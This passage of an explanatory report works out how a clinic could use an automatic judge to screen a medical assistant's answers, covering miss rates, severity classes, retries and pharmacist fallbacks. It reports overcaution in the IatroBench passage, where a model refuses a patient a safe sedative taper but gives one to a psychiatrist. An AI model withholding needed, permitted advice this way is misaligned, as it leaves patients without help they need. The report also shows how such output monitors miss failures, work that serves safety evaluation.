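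Afrasyab's main judge caught all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but it also rejected 45% of the safe ones. Because only six answers were unsafe, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%. The best published result is in *MATRIX* (2025), where a judge detected 99.9% of hazards in simulated patient dialogues and outperformed clinicians in a blinded comparison on 240 of the dialogues. Even if all 240 had contained a hazard and the judge had caught every one, b could still be as high as about 1.2%.

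Some judges are too lenient and others too strict, so the clinic cannot correct for a judge's bias by assuming either. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), a judge gave the top rating to 69% of 88 conversations, while medically trained annotators gave it to 48%. All four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. But in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges scored clinical safety almost a point lower than clinicians did.

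Omissions are the hardest failures for judges to catch. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable. Having the judge list the facts that should be there and check for each one helped, but the most sensitive version still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, at a false alarm rate of 6%.

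For each common drug or symptom, a pharmacist at the clinic can list the warnings an answer must contain, and the judge can check for them one at a time. For the warfarin question, the judge would check, among other things, whether the response tells the patient to get urgent help for black stools. This should be easier for the judge than working out from scratch what is missing, but the clinic would have to test it.

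### Sorting failures by severity

Inspectors commonly sort defects into critical, major and minor, and set a separate limit for each. The clinic can define its classes with a harm scale like Ghafouri's, which follows an American index of medication errors. A critical failure could cause death or permanent harm, or leave the patient needing life support. A major failure could cause temporary harm that needs treatment. A minor failure would at most require monitoring the patient.

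The worst failure in a response should determine its class, as in Bentley and colleagues' scoring. If the judge averaged its marks instead, a kind tone and clear writing could offset advice to take a lethal dose.

To estimate p, the clinic starts from a total unsafe rate of 5%, the lowest that Draelos and colleagues found. About a third of the unsafe answers on mouth ulcers were minor, so the clinic assumes 1.5% minor failures and splits the rest into 2.5% major and 1% critical. That split is a guess, which the clinic should replace once its pharmacists have labelled some of the assistant's responses.

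It then sets a target q for each class, which is the highest outgoing unsafe rate allowed. The targets are 1 in 10,000 for critical failures, 1 in 1,000 for major ones and 1 in 100 for minor ones.

### The judge that the targets demand

The outgoing unsafe rate for a prompt is pb/s. Setting this equal to q and writing out the pass rate s gives

q = pb/(pb + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Solving for b gives the highest miss rate that meets the target:

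b = q(1 − p)(1 − a)/(p(1 − q))

For critical failures, with p = 1%, a = 5% and q = 1 in 10,000, b must be at most about 0.94%.

| Class | Example | p | Target q | Highest b | Unsafe examples needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Calls ibuprofen harmless with warfarin | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 320 |
| Major | Recommends tea tree oil on the eyelids | 2.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 80 |
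| Minor | Gives the wrong time of day for a vitamin | 1.5% | 1 in 100 | 63% | 4 |

The last column gives the number of examples needed for 95% confidence, calculated with the rule of three or its exact form. The limits on b are slightly too high because the formula treats every response outside a class as safe. Allowing for the other two classes lowers the critical limit to 0.91%.

At p = 1%, the clinic would have to label about 32,000 responses to find 320 critical failures. It could instead insert errors into answers that a pharmacist has checked, as Ghafouri did with health-record tasks. This is much faster, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the model's own. They also have to be serious enough. Only 12 of Ghafouri's 416 errors were in the highest harm class, and a judge that catches all 12 could still miss 22% of such errors in general.

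The clinic should apply the formula separately to each category of question, because retries make an average p misleading.

### Which number matters most

The next table changes one number at a time, starting from p = 1%, a = 5% and b = 0.94%. The values for a and b come mostly from the studies above.

| Change | Critical failures per 100,000 answers | Highest b that meets the target | No answer, N = 2 |
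|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.94% | 0.35% |
| p = 0.5% | 5 | 1.9% | 0.30% |
| p = 5% | 52 | 0.18% | 0.9% |
| p = 13.5% | 154 | 0.06% | 3.1% |
| a = 1% | 10 | 0.98% | 0.04% |
| a = 14% | 11 | 0.85% | 2.2% |
| a = 45% | 17 | 0.54% | 21% |
| b = 3% | 32 | 0.94% | 0.35% |
| b = 15% | 159 | 0.94% | 0.34% |

Doubling either p or b roughly doubles the number of dangerous answers. The false alarm rate has little effect on that number, but it largely determines how many patients get no answer. Most of the uncertainty in the number of dangerous answers comes from b. Draelos and colleagues' unsafe rates differ by a factor of less than three, while published miss rates range from 0.1% for hazards in simulated dialogues to more than 60% for omissions in clinical notes.

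### Choosing the retry cap and the fallback

For ordinary questions the clinic sets N = 2. When 1% of responses are unsafe, a single draw leaves about 5.9% of patients without an answer, and a second draw cuts this to 0.35%. If the judge also has to reject the major and minor failures in the table above, these figures rise to about 8.7% and 0.8%. A third draw would add little, so after two rejections the clinic sends the question to a pharmacist.

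Some categories need different settings, because the model is often wrong and a mistake could be fatal. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised the patient to get checked within a day or two.

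If p is 52%, the judge can miss at most 0.009% of unsafe responses, and the clinic would need to test it on about 34,000 unsafe examples without a miss to show this. No realistic filter on the responses is good enough. The clinic should check the question first and, if it might describe an emergency, give the emergency number and connect the patient to a person. CareGuardAI, a safety layer for medical chatbots described in *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots*, also sorts requests by risk.

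This check also needs testing on the most explicit cases. ChatGPT Health showed its crisis message less often when patients with suicidal thoughts mentioned a specific method than when they didn't. A list of alarming words would catch some of these explicit cases, but it could easily miss a patient with ketoacidosis who complains only of thirst and nausea.

For other critical categories, such as bleeding in pregnancy or medicines for infants, the clinic sets N = 1 and uses a nurse or pharmacist as the fallback. Suppose that half of the responses to such a question are unsafe and that the judge misses 15% of the unsafe ones. With a single draw, the patient gets an unsafe answer 7.5% of the time, and 45% of patients are passed to the nurse or pharmacist. Allowing a second draw would raise the rate of unsafe answers to 10.9%. At night, when no pharmacist is available, patients who would have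 been passed on get the clinic's fixed text.

### The harm of withholding advice

The fallback can also do harm. Wu and colleagues calculated that if doctors received no advice and did nothing, 37% of cases would carry a risk of severe harm, a higher share than with advice from any model they tested. The share would be far lower, though not zero, for everyday questions.

Suppose one in 100 patients who get no answer comes to serious harm as a result. With N = 1, about 594 of every 10,000 patients with ordinary questions would get no answer, and about six of them would be seriously harmed. The judge that meets the critical target would let through about one critical failure in the same 10,000 requests. With N = 2, only 35 patients would get no answer, and the number of critical failures would hardly change. So for ordinary questions, a second draw probably prevents more harm than it causes.

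Patients can also receive an answer that withholds what they need. In 54 of the 60 medical scenarios in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), the right answer conflicts with a model's likely safety training, and in the other six, caution is correct. In one of the 54, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, but gave one when the request came from a psychiatrist.

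In scenarios that Gringras audited in detail, five models took 82% of the necessary but sensitive steps when a doctor asked and 69% when a patient asked. For steps that were not sensitive, the difference was about two percentage points. Gringras chose these scenarios because they were difficult, so the results do not show how often models withhold advice in ordinary use.

An automatic judge may miss this harm. Gringras's main judge found no harmful omission in 87% of the responses that a more detailed evaluation had marked as having one. Two physicians who used the same scoring guide agreed with the judge about as well as with each other. Gringras therefore blames the guide, which limited how severely anyone could mark a refusal that referred the patient to help. The clinic's specification should count leaving out necessary advice as a failure. Otherwise the judge will accept any response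 that just says to see a doctor, and redrawing will make such responses more common.

### When no available judge is good enough

Suppose the best judge the clinic can find misses 15% of critical failures, as the best of Bentley and colleagues' four judges did. About 159 of every 100,000 answers would then contain a critical failure, which is 16 times the target.

The clinic could try to lower p, the rate of critical failures. To meet the target with this judge, it would have to cut p from 1 in 100 responses to about 1 in 1,600. Giving the model current medical references is a promising start, since the tools that did this had the lowest error rates in Wu and colleagues' tests.

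Telling the model to be more cautious is easier but can make it less useful. Afrasyab's cautious prompt halved the rate of unsafe answers, as measured by the main judge, but it also cut correct diagnoses from 80% to 50% in cases where the model had enough information. The drop was only two percentage points for GPT-5.5 but 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The clinic would have to test any such prompt on its own model and count how many good answers it loses.

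It could also add a judge that makes different mistakes, though a second language model may not be different enough. Ghafouri measured how much more often judges flagged faulty runs than correct ones. The difference was 81 percentage points for the best single judge and only about 85 for all six combined. Adding simple programmed rules helped more. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the errors and the rules caught 71%, but together they caught 97%.

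Rules are good at catching when an agent reports an action it never took, such as submitting an order. Ghafouri's rules caught all of these errors, while the judges caught 80% on average. If the clinic's assistant reads patient records, a rule can also confirm that it has opened the right one. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires at least two identifiers for each patient, so the rule should compare two, such as name and date of birth. Ghafouri's results don't show how many false alarms such rules cause, because the study included correct runs only if they had already passed the rules.

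If rules and judges together brought b down to 3%, the clinic would meet its target only where p was at most 0.32%. It could achieve this by limiting the service to questions that the model answers well. In Draelos and colleagues' study, physicians accepted the responses of all four chatbots to 80 of the 222 questions. The clinic could begin with the categories in which its own pharmacists find the fewest failures. If about 1,000 labelled responses in a category contained no critical failure, the clinic could be 95% confident that p was below 0.3% there. A p of 0.3% would leave almost no margin for error in b, so the clinic should open only categories where it expects p to be much lower.

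Before patients see any answers, the clinic can run the whole system in what *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) calls "silent mode". The assistant and judge process real questions while staff answer the patients as usual, and the pharmacists compare the results.

If the system still misses the target, the clinic has to decide whether to deploy it. Withholding it may not protect patients who would otherwise ask a public chatbot with no medical filter, which is an argument for a looser target. But even a target of 1 in 1,000 for critical failures would require a judge with a miss rate of at most 9.4%. Only one of Ghafouri's six judges missed so few errors, and it rejected 14% of the correct runs. Until the clinic has a judge that meets its chosen target, a pharmacist should approve every answer before the patient sees it.
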